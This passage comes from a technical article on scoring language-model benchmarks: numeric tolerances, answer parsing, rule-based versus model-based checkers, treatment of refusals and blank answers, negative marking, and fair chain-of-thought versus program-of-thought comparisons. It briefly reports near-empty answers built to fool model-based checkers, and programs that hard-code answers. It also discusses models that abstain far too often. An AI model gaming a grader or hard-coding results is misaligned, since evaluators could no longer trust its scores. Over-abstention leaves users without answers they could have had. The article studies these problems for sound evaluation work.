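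Soft scoring also makes mistakes, because it accepts a response that mentions the right number for the wrong reason. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered one question with "Dorothy has 4 Facebook friends. James has 16 Facebook friends." The reference answer was 16, but the soft rule would also have accepted this response if the reference had been 4. The strict score is therefore too low, and the soft score may be too high. An evaluator could accept final answers whose only number is the right one and have a person read the rest.

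### When two numbers are equal

Exact comparison is too strict for most program output because computers store most decimals approximately. Python, for example, calculates 0.1 + 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004. One remedy is to round the output before comparing it, as Chen and colleagues did for PoT on GSM8K and two other sets of word problems. If the correct answer is 21, rounding to a whole number would fix an output of 20.9999999, but it would also cause a wrong output of 20.6 to be marked correct.

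The other remedy is a tolerance. If *p* is the model's answer and *r* is the reference, an absolute tolerance *A* accepts the answer when

|p − r| ≤ A

A relative tolerance *R* allows a difference in proportion to the reference:

|p − r| ≤ R × |r|

The two rules behave very differently for small and large numbers:

| Reference | Accepted with A = 0.01 | Accepted with R = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.05 | 0.03996 to 0.04004 |
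| 25,000 | 24,999.99 to 25,000.01 | 24,975 to 25,025 |

If 0.04 is a growth rate of 4%, the absolute tolerance accepts anything from 3% to 5%. If 25,000 is a number of employees, the relative tolerance accepts a count that is off by 25. A relative tolerance also allows no error when the reference answer is zero, so evaluators often combine it with a very small absolute tolerance.

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, audited four checkers, one of which accepted wrong answers to problems with large numbers because it used a relative tolerance of 0.0001. When test answers were off by one, this checker rejected all of them if the reference answer was below 10,000 and accepted all of them if it was 10,000 or more. Overall, it accepted 16.0% of these wrong answers.

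In PoT, a loop that runs once too often can make a count off by one. With a relative tolerance of 0.001, this error passes once the correct count reaches about 1,000. Evaluators should therefore require an exact match for counts and use tolerances only for measurements, rates and sums of money.

### A finance question under different rules

Rounding is a bigger problem in finance, where answers are often percentages. Suppose a company's sales rise from $5,263 million to $6,024 million, and the question asks for the percentage increase. PoT's program is:

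```python
ans = (6024 - 5263) / 5263
```

The program returns 0.144594 (to six decimals). The CoT response ends, "Sales rose by about 14.5%." Both methods did the right calculation and differ only in the form of the answer.

An evaluator has to convert a percentage such as 14.5 to a fraction before comparing it with 0.1446, because no sensible tolerance will match the two numbers as written. The evaluator could instead accept answers that are off by a factor of 100, but this would also excuse a program that multiplied by 100 by mistake. Stating the required unit in the question is safer.

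After the conversion, the result depends on the answer key as well as the matching rule:

| Reference in the key | Matching rule | PoT | CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.5% | Exact match | Wrong | Right |
| 14.5% | Relative tolerance of 0.01 | Right | Right |
| 0.14459 | Relative tolerance of 0.001 | Right | Wrong |
| 0.14459 | Relative tolerance of 0.01 | Right | Right |

Strict matching against a rounded answer key favours CoT, while a tight tolerance against an unrounded key favours PoT. The rounded answer of 14.5% differs from the unrounded value by about 0.28% in relative terms, so it fails a 0.1% tolerance but passes a 1% tolerance.

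With a fixed answer key, adding a tolerance to exact matching can only change answers from marked wrong to marked right, but it can still reverse a ranking. In an invented set of 100 finance questions, PoT solves 76 and CoT solves 70. If exact matching rejects ten of PoT's correct answers because they are unrounded, and none of CoT's, PoT scores 66% and CoT leads by four points. A suitable tolerance would accept those ten answers and put PoT ahead by six points.

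Chen and colleagues used a relative tolerance of 0.001 on FinQA, a set of questions about company reports. They describe this as relaxing the evaluation for CoT, because language models can't calculate precisely with large numbers or long decimals. Their wording leaves open whether PoT's answers got the same tolerance. For two other financial datasets, they used the official scoring scripts. The results with Codex were:

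| Dataset | CoT | PoT |
|---|---|---|
| FinQA | 40.4% | 64.5% |
| ConvFinQA | 45.6% | 64.6% |
| TATQA | 61.4% | 69.0% |

Chen and colleagues attribute the large leads on FinQA and ConvFinQA mainly to CoT's arithmetic errors with large numbers. This is plausible, but an answer like the 14.5% above would still fall outside their tolerance if the answer key had five decimals, so some of the 24-point lead on FinQA could come from rounding.

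They gave CoT a calculator for word problems, which raised its GSM8K score from 63.1% to 65.4%, but they report no such result for the financial datasets, where it would have helped to test their explanation. Another test would be to score the same CoT responses with a tolerance of 0.01 and inspect the answers whose marks change.

Rounding can also split the vote when a majority vote is taken over repeated answers to the same question, because 14.5% and 14.46% might count as different answers. Split votes were probably not the main reason that CoT gained little from voting on FinQA, however. Voting over 40 responses raised CoT's score by 4.0 points on FinQA, compared with 14.9 on GSM8K, but PoT, whose unrounded results should agree exactly, gained only 3.6 points on FinQA.

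### Fractions, lists and symbolic answers

Programs can also return things other than ordinary numbers. With SymPy, the Python algebra library, the bookshelf problem might end like this:

```python
ans = solve(2*x + 8 - 50, x)
```

A program may return `[21]`, a list containing one number, which fails a strict comparison with 21. Solving an equation such as x² = 9 gives `[-3, 3]`, even if the question asks for the length of a fence, which can't be negative. A program that uses exact fractions may return 1/3 when the answer key has 0.333.

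An evaluator can safely take the number out of a one-element list and convert an exact fraction to a decimal. If the question asks for all solutions, the software should compare them as a set, so that their order doesn't matter. The fence question needs more care, because if the software picks the element that matches the key, PoT gets credit even though the program didn't single out an answer. It is better to count the list as having no usable answer, or to use a prompt that requires the program to return a single number.

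Symbolic answers cause similar problems for CoT. The old leaderboard software rejected 0.333333 when the reference answer was 1/3, "k = 1" when it was 1, and sets written differently from the reference. Hugging Face found that Math-Verify raised scores most in algebra (8.27 points) and prealgebra (6.93), and suggests this is because answers in those subjects are often sets or matrices.

The announcement also states that Math-Verify had "completely fixed" the listed problems, but later tests found other faults. Xin rewrote correct answers without changing their meaning, for example by adding a full stop or a line break. Math-Verify's default settings accepted 79.9% of these rewrites, and a setting for plain expressions accepted 53.8%. The two settings disagreed on 49.9% of cases. A simpler program, which cleans up text before comparing it, accepted 95.2%.

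The rewrites don't occur this often in real responses, so these figures are not estimates of lost accuracy. Xin also scored each checker only on the forms it was meant to handle, which makes the overall rates hard to compare. The results for particular forms are more useful:

| Form of a correct answer | Math-Verify, default | Math-Verify, plain expressions | Text clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a box | 75.1% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
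| With a unit | 100.0% | 50.0% | 100.0% |
| With a percent sign | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| After "The answer is" | 39.6% | 28.2% | 48.9% |
| In scientific notation | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The percent-sign row covers only 20 cases. Most of these forms are normal in prose and rare in program output, so a poor checker will usually lower CoT scores more than program scores. Scientific notation is the exception, since Python prints 0.00001 as `1e-05`.

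### False rejections and false acceptances

Rules can't cover every way of writing an answer, so some evaluators have a language model compare the response with the reference answer. Much of the research on these checkers comes from reinforcement learning, where a model is rewarded for answers the checker accepts, but they can also score benchmarks.

A checker can reject correct answers or accept wrong ones, and a single accuracy figure does not distinguish these errors. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies and find that when rules for matching answers err, they mostly reject correct answers, while language models more often err by accepting wrong ones. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three rule-based checkers on four sets of mathematics problems. *General-Reasoner* (2025) compared a rule-based checker with its own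 trained model on questions from many subjects.

| Source and checker | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Joshi, rules on 500 MATH problems | 10.4% | 0% |
| Gupta and Joshi, language model on the same problems | 16.2% | 33.6% |
| Huang and colleagues, rules | 14% on average | Rate not given |
| *General-Reasoner*, rules | 77.8% | Not measured |
| *General-Reasoner*, trained model | 21.3% | Not measured |

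Huang and colleagues report that more than 99% of the answers their rules accepted were correct. The share of wrong answers accepted could still be above 1%, because it also depends on how many wrong answers there were. The rules rejected 22% of correct answers on the hardest dataset. They also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, apparently because those models solve questions whose answers are harder to compare. Rule-based scoring can therefore understate a strong model's lead.

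*General-Reasoner* tested rules on 50,000 answers that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct. Its figures look much worse for rules, but some of those judgments may be wrong, and a checker that accepted every answer would have scored perfectly. The rules did worst on lists and text, which are less common in mathematics benchmarks.

The two kinds of error have different effects on a comparison. Let *t* be a method's true accuracy, *n* the share of correct answers that the checker rejects, and *m* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The measured score is

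t × (1 − n) + (1 − t) × m

If *n* and *m* are the same for two methods, the measured gap between their scores is (1 − n − m) times the true gap. At the rates for the 500 MATH problems, that is about 90% of the true gap with the rules and only 50% with the language model. Methods with true accuracies of 80% and 60% would score 71.7% and 53.8% with the rules, and 73.8% and 63.7% with the language model. The language model's scores are closer to the true accuracies, but the gap between them is 10.1 points instead of 20.

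A checker's errors can reverse the ranking of two methods only if its error rates differ between them. Suppose CoT answers 78% of questions correctly and PoT answers 74% correctly, and the checker accepts no wrong answers. If it rejects 10% of CoT's correct answers because they contain units, but only 2% of PoT's, CoT scores 70.2% and PoT scores 72.5%. Evaluators should therefore measure, separately for each method, how often the checker rejects correct answers and how often it accepts wrong ones.

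Model-based checkers may be better than the 33.6% suggests. Many of those in the training studies are small because they have to judge huge numbers of responses quickly. GPT-4o, which Huang and colleagues used for their reference judgments, agreed closely with human readers (Cohen's kappa of 0.93). Someone scoring a few thousand benchmark answers can usually use a stronger model.

Combining rules with a language model also works well. Huang and colleagues applied rules first and sent only the rejected answers to a language model. This recognised about three percentage points more of the correct answers than rules alone, and more than 98% of the accepted answers were still right. Unlike the BERT-as-a-Judge fallback described earlier, this combination also rechecks answers that the rules found but failed to match. It can't catch wrong answers that the rules accepted, such as Xin's off-by-one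 cases.

An evaluator using this combination should record crashed or truncated programs as failures before a model-based checker grades their output. When Huang and colleagues submitted near-empty answers such as a single "{", a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for mathematics accepted 29.7% of them, while one checker trained to give a verdict without writing out its reasoning accepted 0.2%. They chose these answers to fool the checkers, but a crashed or truncated program can leave similar fragments.

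### The "$5" example and DeepSeek-R1's change of rank

*Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025), a news article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes a benchmark where the reference answer was "$5" and the scoring software rejected "5 dollars" and "$5.00". The article also reports that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place after researchers revised a benchmark.

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) connects the rise to the revision of invalid questions in GSM8K. About 5% of the questions were invalid, for reasons that can include ambiguous wording, wrong answer keys and faulty grading. The paper doesn't attribute the rise to grading, so it doesn't show that better answer matching caused it. Strong models' scores on GSM8K are also close together, so a few questions can probably move a model many places.

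The study's method can still help find matching errors. For each question, Truong and colleagues compare which models got it right with the models' overall scores. Stronger models should usually do better, so a question they miss more often than weaker models is worth checking. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the flagged questions had real faults. A question with "$5" in the key could be flagged if the stronger models tend to write "$5.00".

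The method is less useful when the software misreads nearly all of a model's answers, as happened with DeepSeek's boxed answers on the old leaderboard. The model's overall score then falls along with its score on each question, so no single question looks unusual. To catch this fault, the evaluator has to read a sample of rejected answers from every model and method.

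## Scoring refusals and blank answers

Better matching can't help when a response contains no answer. The model may say it doesn't know, refuse to discuss the subject, or write something the software can't read. The server may also fail before the model responds. All four cases can leave the same empty field in the results file, but they should be treated differently.

### Four kinds of blank

| Kind of blank | What the raw log usually contains | Easily mistaken for |
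|---|---|---|
| Honest uncertainty | A complete response that gives a reason for not answering | An unreadable response, because the parser finds no letter or number |
| Safety refusal | A disclaimer from the model, or a policy message from its provider | Honest uncertainty, because both may begin "I can't answer" |
| Unreadable response | An answer in an unexpected form | A refusal, if the software records only an empty field |
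| Technical error | An error code, a timeout, or nothing | A refusal, for the same reason |

In *JMed48k*, Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models 2,579 questions from Japanese medical licensing exams twice, once with the accompanying images and once without. Without the images, GPT-5 declined to answer 11.2% of the questions and GPT-5 mini 20.3%. These responses followed the required format, with an empty list in place of the answer and an explanation that the figure was missing. A script that checked only the answer field could have logged them as format failures. Google's Gemma 4 31B sometimes gave a short refusal as its answer, so a script that counted only empty lists would miss some of its refusals.

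Honest uncertainty is harder to spot in PoT. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, made GSM8K problems unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question. The bookshelf problem would become "How many books are on the lower shelf?" A careful model might respond with this program:

```python
raise ValueError("the number of books is not given")
```

This is a good response, but the log will show a runtime error, while code from a model that made up a total of 50 books would run without an error.

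When answers are in prose, the evaluator often needs a language model to recognise abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues used a small Llama model, which agreed with hand labels 88% of the time. At that error rate, a difference of a few points between two models' abstention rates could come from the judge. Stronger judges do better. In *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether AI agents stop when they should, GPT-5.4 disagreed with the majority of human readers on only 4 of 200 responses. The judge's prompt also excluded system errors from abstention.

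The "technical error" category can hide model failures. Liu and colleagues excluded 83 runs that ended without a usable response, but in 77 of them the agent had used up its limit of 30 turns, which is closer to a wrong answer than to a server fault. When they counted all 83 as failures, Claude Opus 4.7 moved ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, by 58.2% to 57.4%, though the gap is too small to be meaningful under either scoring rule.

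Safety refusals can lead to uneven scoring. *Promptception* (2025), a study of how prompts affect models that read images, counts unreadable responses as wrong but drops GPT-4o's safety refusals from the total. The stated aim of measuring understanding rather than content moderation is reasonable, but dropping refusals can raise a model's score. If a model refuses 50 of 1,000 questions and gets 665 of the others right, it scores 70.0% if the evaluator drops the refusals and 66.5% if the evaluator counts them as wrong. Evaluators should apply such an exemption to every model and report how many questions they dropped.

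### What a guess is worth

Ordinary accuracy gives one mark for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. On a question with *k* options, a blind guess therefore earns 1/*k* of a mark on average, while declining to answer always earns nothing.

Negative marking can change this. If a wrong answer costs *w* marks, a blind guess earns on average

1/*k* − *w*·(*k* − 1)/*k*

which is zero when **w = 1/(k − 1)**. The penalty is a third of a mark with four options and a ninth with ten. It cancels only blind guessing. A model that has ruled out two of four options will be right half the time, so it still gains a third of a mark on average by answering.

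Chow's rule, named after a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow, covers the general case. Let *R*, *W* and *B* be the marks for a right answer, a wrong answer and a blank, and let *p* be the probability that the model's answer is right. Answering earns *pR* + (1 − *p*)*W* on average, which is more than *B* when

**p > (B − W)/(R − W)**

If a right answer earns one mark, a blank earns none and a wrong answer loses *w* marks, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *w*/(1 + *w*). This threshold is 50% when a wrong answer loses one mark and 75% when it loses three. On a multiple-choice question with *k* options, a penalty of 1/(*k* − 1) sets the threshold at 1/*k*, the accuracy of a blind guess. Ordinary accuracy has no penalty for wrong answers, so its threshold is zero.

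Suppose two models take a test of 200 four-option questions. Each can answer 120 correctly, can eliminate two wrong options on another 40, and can only guess at random on the last 40. One model always answers and gets 120 + 20 + 10 = 150 right on average. The other answers only when it doesn't have to guess, and gets 120 right.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence threshold | Always answers | Declines when unsure |
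|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.0% | 60.0% |
| 1/3 | 25% | 66.7% | 60.0% |
| 1 | 50% | 50.0% | 60.0% |

With a penalty of a third, the blind guesses add nothing, but the model that declines still scores lower because it also skips questions it had narrowed down. The two models tie at a penalty of 0.6, which corresponds to a threshold of 37.5%. That threshold equals the first model's accuracy on the 80 questions the second declined (30 out of 80).

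The effect can be just as large with real models. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote 194 questions about Arctic research, each with four possible answers and a fifth option for abstaining. The table shows results for four of their eight models on the version in which one of the four answers was right. The shares of right and wrong answers are approximate because they had to be calculated from the overall accuracy and abstention rates.

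| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, penalty 1/3 | Score, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 57.5% | 42.3% | 0.2% | 43.4 | 15.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 55.5% | 38.1% | 6.4% | 42.8 | 17.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44.7% | 19.2% | 36.1% | 38.3 | 25.5 |
| ChatGPT Astra | 34.1% | 2.9% | 63.0% | 33.1 | 31.2 |

Increasing the penalty for a wrong answer from a third of a mark to a full mark reverses the ranking of all four models. Astra was right about 92% of the time when it answered, but it answered only 37% of the questions. Sol answered almost every question and was right 58% of the time. Astra overtakes Sol once the penalty reaches about 0.6 marks.

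A high abstention rate doesn't prove that a model can tell when to abstain. In a second version of the test, Wilcox and colleagues replaced the right answer with another wrong one, so abstaining was the only correct choice. Abstention rose by only 5 points on average, far less than the 63-point spread between models on the first version. Some of the abstentions on the first version may also have been sensible, because no expert checked the questions.

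### Software that guesses for the model

Some evaluation software picks an answer when the model gives none. *MMLU-Pro* (2024) searches each response for an answer using two patterns and, if neither matches, selects an option at random. With ten options, a random choice earns a tenth of a mark on average.

The credit depends on how often the software fails to read a model's answers. If we apply this rule to the shares of unreadable responses that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found on MMLU-Pro with their own parser, OLMo-3 32B gains 1.7 points, Llama-3 3B gains 4.7 and EuroLLM 1.7B gains 7.0, while Phi-4 gains less than 0.1. The credit for each unreadable response is much larger on MMLU, where questions have four options. The parser found no answer in 94.1% of EuroLLM 1.7B's MMLU responses, so random selection would give that model about 23.5 points.

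*ABCD* (2026), a study of bias in multiple-choice tests, relies less on random choice. If the patterns fail, the software compares the model's last sentence with the options, and it chooses at random only if the model gave no answer. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) gives each invalid response a quarter of a mark instead of choosing at random. That study showed models the options without the question, and this strange prompt could easily have caused invalid responses. It also reports results with invalid responses marked wrong, and its conclusions don't change.

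Crediting blanks seems like the opposite of negative marking, but on average both produce the same ranking. If a model gets *C* of *N* questions right and *W* wrong, and leaves *B* blank, then

C + B/k = N/k + ((k − 1)/k)·(C − W/(k − 1))

The last bracket is the score with negative marking. The rest of the right-hand side is the same for every model, so the two scores always put models in the same order.

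The best argument for giving unanswered questions chance-level credit is that a model that declines then does no worse on average than one that guesses blindly. But responses lost to broken formatting or server errors also get this credit, and the reported accuracy includes answers the model never gave. An evaluator who wants to remove the advantage of guessing can openly use negative marking and count a response as an abstention only when the model actually declined to answer.

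There is no common practice for scoring refusals and blank answers. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) compared nine answer extractors and found five different ways of handling a response with no readable answer. Treatment can vary even within one toolkit, such as the widely used lm-evaluation-harness. Its strict filter for GSM8K returns the text "[invalid]", which can't match any reference answer. Its default MMLU test compares the probabilities of the answer options instead of extracting an answer from a response, so a model that would have said "I don't know" is still assigned an answer.

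### When a failed proof counts as "uncertain"

On FOLIO and similar logic benchmarks, the label "uncertain" means that the premises prove neither the statement nor its negation. This is a claim about the premises, unlike "I don't know", but a solver-based method can easily confuse the two. If a prover finds no proof of either the statement or its negation, the premises may leave the question open, the translation may have lost a premise, or the prover may have run out of time.

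If the software labels all these cases "uncertain", a failure is marked correct whenever "uncertain" is the right label. Canoğlu and Qara used 182 FOLIO questions with balanced labels, so a solver that failed on every question would score about a third. If "uncertain" was the right label for a third of the FOLIO questions on which Pan and colleagues' GPT-4 formulations failed, the rule would add as many marks as random guessing. Those marks would be enough to match CoT's score, although the solver would have contributed nothing to them.

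Methods that take a majority vote, such as LINC, need a rule for errors too. Suppose a model translates one problem ten times, and four translations lead to a proof that the statement is true while six crash. If crashes count as votes for "uncertain", that label wins six to four. If the software ignores them, the answer is "true".

Language models also overuse the label "uncertain". On ProverQA, a set of long deduction problems, the models in Canoğlu and Qara's system first gave this answer on 47.4% of questions, though the dataset's labels were balanced. A prover took over whenever the models answered "uncertain", and across all four datasets it corrected 326 wrong verdicts and changed 19 right ones to wrong. In at least those 326 cases, a proof existed and the models had failed to find it.

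A solver can confirm that a question is open by finding two situations that fit all the premises, one where the statement is true and one where it is false. If the search runs out of time, the evaluator should log a failure rather than "uncertain". Reporting accuracy separately for each label helps identify methods that turn failures into "uncertain", because they will do well on questions with that label and badly on the others.

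### Counting every blank as wrong

Xun and colleagues count refusals, unreadable responses, technical errors and missing results as wrong. This keeps the number of questions the same for every model and prevents a model from raising its score by skipping hard ones. They also argue that a licensing exam measures correct answers, not the ability to abstain. The rule is simple and hard to exploit, but it rewards guessing and doesn't distinguish a server fault from a lack of knowledge.

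It can also exaggerate the difference between two conditions. Xun and colleagues measured the effect of images by subtracting accuracy without them from accuracy with them. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini declined to answer mainly when the images were missing, so the treatment of refusals changes the result:

| Treatment of refusals | Image effect, GPT-5 | Image effect, GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 22.9 points | 23.1 points |
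| Drop the question | 17.0 points | 12.2 points |
| Credit the accuracy of a forced guess | 20.1 points | 18.1 points |

GPT-5 mini has the largest image effect of the 20 models tested if refusals count as wrong. If the other models' figures stay the same, it falls to third with credit for forced guesses and to sixth if the evaluator drops the refused questions. Xun and colleagues call counting refusals as wrong the most conservative treatment. This is true for accuracy, but here it gives the largest estimate of the image effect.

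The same can happen when comparing CoT with PoT. If a model outputs "I don't know" in prose but always produces a number when asked for a program, counting those non-answers as wrong will add to PoT's lead. Some of that lead will come from lucky guesses rather than running code.

As a control, Xun and colleagues asked the two models for their best guess on 746 questions they had previously refused. GPT-5 got 25.0% right and GPT-5 mini got 24.5%, compared with about 20% expected by chance. On the questions they had answered without images, they got 64% and 62% right. The models had therefore refused mostly questions on which they could do little better than chance, which supports interpreting the refusals as expressions of real uncertainty. If the models had been withholding answers out of caution, their guesses should have been much more accurate.

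However, the models did slightly better than chance, so they lost some marks by declining to answer. GPT-5 mini lost about 5 points of accuracy this way when tested without images.

### Scoring abstention separately

In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) argues that benchmarks should record three outcomes: right, wrong and abstained. Evaluators would publish abstention rates and rank the models under a range of penalties for wrong answers, because mistakes cause different amounts of harm in medicine and in creative writing. They would also check whether models' stated confidence matches how often they are right. Safety refusals would stay in safety benchmarks, since a model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may know the answer.

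Ravikumar reports that Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) also want to rescore the main benchmarks and propose testing models at stated confidence targets. By Chow's rule, an instruction to answer only when at least 75% sure is equivalent to a penalty of three marks for a wrong answer. Stating the target lets the model adjust its behaviour, so the test is fairer than one that adds a penalty afterwards.

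In his own example, Ravikumar added the penalty after the models had answered, by rescoring published results for eight models from 2024 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. GPT-4o got 38.2% right and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9%, but GPT-4o attempted 99% of the questions and Sonnet only 65%. GPT-4o therefore had 9.3 points more right answers but also 24.7 points more wrong ones. Sonnet moves ahead if each wrong answer loses more than about 0.38 marks. With a penalty of one mark, Sonnet ranks second and GPT-4o sixth.

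At that penalty, all eight models score below zero, so a model that declined every question would rank first. Ravikumar accepts that declining would be the right decision if mistakes really did that much harm, but notes that the result doesn't measure capability. This is one reason to publish scores for a range of penalties. Doing so still doesn't settle which ranking matters most, and people will probably keep quoting a single number.

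Abstention scoring needs a reliable answer key, because a model earns nothing for declining a faulty question but gets a mark for matching an error in the key. Models also need a clear way to decline. Ravikumar expects companies to train their own models to decline, which would put open models at a disadvantage unless the prompt explains how.

The objection he takes most seriously is that developers have already improved abstention through training, without any change to the benchmarks. He replies partly by citing Kirichenko and colleagues, who found that training models to reason reduced abstention by 24% on average. But this average covers only two pairs of models, all from 2025 or earlier, and Astra's 63% abstention rate on the Arctic questions shows that a recent model can abstain too much. Separate scoring is useful whether models abstain too little or too much, because accuracy alone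 hides both errors.

### Whether silence counts as abstention

An agent can avoid a harmful action without saying that anything is wrong. Liu and colleagues' benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks, each with one version that the agent should carry out and one that it should decline, for example because the instructions contradict each other. The agent passes a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always declines scores zero and a blank answer sheet can't rank first.

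In 17.8% of the runs where agents should have declined, they took no harmful action but didn't explain why or ask a question. Liu and colleagues count these runs as failures, and also report scores with half credit and full credit:

| Model | Silence fails | Half credit | Full credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.4% | 67.0% | 74.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.1% | 61.6% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.6% | 59.0% | 65.5% |
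| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.1% | 51.4% | 62.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33.5% | 45.5% | 57.6% |

Giving half credit for silence hardly changes the order of the 17 models (its rank correlation with the original order is 0.958). Full credit changes the order more (0.809), and Opus 4.7 falls from second to fifth because it was rarely silent and so had little to gain. Even with half credit, Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Opus grows from 0.3 points to 5.4.

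Liu and colleagues count silence as a failure because it gives the user nothing to act on. Full credit for silence makes sense if the only aim is to prevent harm, but the evaluator can't tell whether a silent agent noticed the problem or just stopped. Half credit is a compromise, but the exact amount has no clear justification. Similarly, when a program ends without printing anything, the model may have declined to answer or left out a `print` statement. Unless the model's response shows which happened, the evaluator has no basis for treating the blank as abstention.

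## Designing and reporting a fair comparison

Suppose an evaluator gives one model the same 1,000 four-option questions twice, once with CoT and once with PoT. CoT gets 700 right and 280 wrong, and the software can't read the other 20 responses. PoT gets 690 right and 130 wrong, and 180 programs fail. Depending on the failure policy, the evaluator could report any of these results:

| Failure policy | CoT | PoT | PoT's lead |
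|---|---|---|---|
| Count failures wrong | 70.0% | 69.0% | −1.0 |
| Guess at random (average) | 70.5% | 73.5% | +3.0 |
| CoT answers PoT's failures, right 55% of the time | 70.0% | 78.9% | +8.9 |
| Drop failures | 71.4% | 84.1% | +12.7 |

An evaluator who chooses the policy after seeing this table is also choosing which method wins. The numbers are invented, but the Logic-LM results showed the same pattern.

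### Fixing the rules before the run

The evaluator should write down a failure policy before running anything, including what counts as a usable answer, how many retries each method gets, what happens to a question that still has no usable answer after those retries, and which score is the main one.

Which score to use as the main one depends on the purpose of the comparison. For comparing the two methods by themselves, the best default is to count failures as wrong, because every question stays in the total and neither method uses answers from the other. Someone choosing a system to use will care more about the score for PoT with its fallback, which should be reported under its own name. Scores under the other policies can go in a supplementary table.

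A rule can be bad even if it was written in advance. For example, if the software doesn't strip code fences, a strict policy will produce hundreds of false failures. Researchers can prevent this by first testing the whole procedure on separate questions, fixing any problems, and then keeping the rules unchanged.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI bodies, recommends a similar split. It suggests using two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final result, and calls tuning on the reported questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes. Here that split would leave only 200 to 300 questions for the final result and roughly double the margin of error. The guidance also says that the absolute size of each set matters more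 than the percentages. In this case, 100 extra questions would probably be enough to debug a prompt and an extractor.

### Formats that each method can follow

PoT can't avoid demanding a format, so the comparison is unfair if the demand itself makes the model reason worse. Tam and colleagues raised this concern in *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024). As Canoğlu and Qara summarise it, strict output formats can degrade reasoning, and stricter formats do more damage, partly because a model may give its answer before its reasoning. This can easily happen in JSON, a data format with named fields:

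```
{"answer": "B", "reasoning": "4 of the 12 marbles are red, so ..."}
```

Models write from left to right, so this one answers B before it has done any reasoning. Putting the reasoning field first fixes this while keeping the JSON format.

*Say What You Mean*, a reply published the same year, objected that the prompts asking for JSON gave the model less help with the task than those asking for prose. If so, some or all of the loss would come from the prompts.

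Later tests suggest that unequal prompts can't be the whole explanation. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), the prose prompt carried the same information as the JSON instructions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% in every format, but the smaller Claude Haiku lost 36 points with JSON. Haiku scored 80.7% with the matched prose prompt, so the extra detail in the instructions did not cause the drop. The weaker models recovered 80–87% of the lost accuracy when they could reason first and add the structure afterwards.

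*The Format Tax* (2026) found that requiring a specific output format lowered accuracy in every open-weight model it tested, while recent closed models lost little or no accuracy. Most of the loss came from asking for the format in the prompt. Grammar-constrained decoding, in which software blocks any token that would break the format, added little to it. Changing the content of the prompt didn't recover the lost accuracy, but letting the model reason freely first and format its answer afterward recovered most of it.

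Requiring a strict format lowers the accuracy of weaker models, even with matched prompts, but has little effect on stronger ones. It is less certain how far this applies to PoT, because a program can contain the reasoning, whereas a JSON object mostly records a result.

Canoğlu and Qara's own check is less informative than it looks because it didn't test free prose. Their system asks for a whole proof as a JSON object, with a free-text reasoning field at the start of each part. Its first verdicts were about as accurate as CoT's on ProverQA and 0.4 to 1.4 points more accurate on the other three datasets. But their CoT condition also used a structured output, with two fields, so they compared a long structured format with a short one.

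In PoT, the model should reason in prose before it writes the program, and the evaluator should run only the final code block. Reasoning first makes it easier for the model to hard-code an answer, so the evaluator should also rerun programs with changed numbers, as described earlier.

The prompts should also give each method equal help. If CoT gets four worked examples, PoT should get the same four questions with programs as solutions, and both prompts should state the required units and rounding. Researchers should test each format with every model, since Logic-LM's old prompts stopped working on newer models. Canoğlu and Qara added instructions to repair those prompts and published the exact wording, so readers can judge whether the additions helped Logic-LM in other ways.

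### Equal budgets

Reasoning methods can differ in how many tokens, calls and retries they use, and a comparison can't always equalize all three. Suppose a prose answer takes 300 tokens and a program takes 150. CoT then uses 1,000 calls and 300,000 output tokens, while PoT with a CoT fallback uses 1,180 calls but only 204,000 tokens. The evaluator should report both calls and tokens, and the token count should include any hidden tokens that a reasoning model generates before it responds.

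Methods given the same settings can still differ in how many model calls and retries they get. Canoğlu and Qara chose one reasoning setting per model before the evaluation and kept it for every method, which removes one source of unfairness. But their own system also translates each proof step into logic separately. Proofs average 4.4 steps on the three datasets where "uncertain" is a possible label, so the system needs at least five calls per question on average, while CoT needs one. They also allowed one retry for the proof and one for each translation, so a method with more calls had more chances to repair a mistake.

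A simple rule is to give each method one retry whenever it produces no usable answer, whether because of a crash or a missing answer letter. For PoT, the second request can include the error message, and for CoT, a note that the answer was unreadable. The request must not reveal whether an earlier answer was right.

The fallback raises a harder question, because PoT gets a second chance on 180 questions. Would CoT do as well with two attempts?

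One version applies the same fallback rule to CoT, so a second CoT response replaces the first only if the first was unreadable. If the second response is right on 11 of those 20 questions, CoT reaches 71.1% with 1,020 calls. PoT with the fallback still leads by 7.8 points, but it uses 160 more calls.

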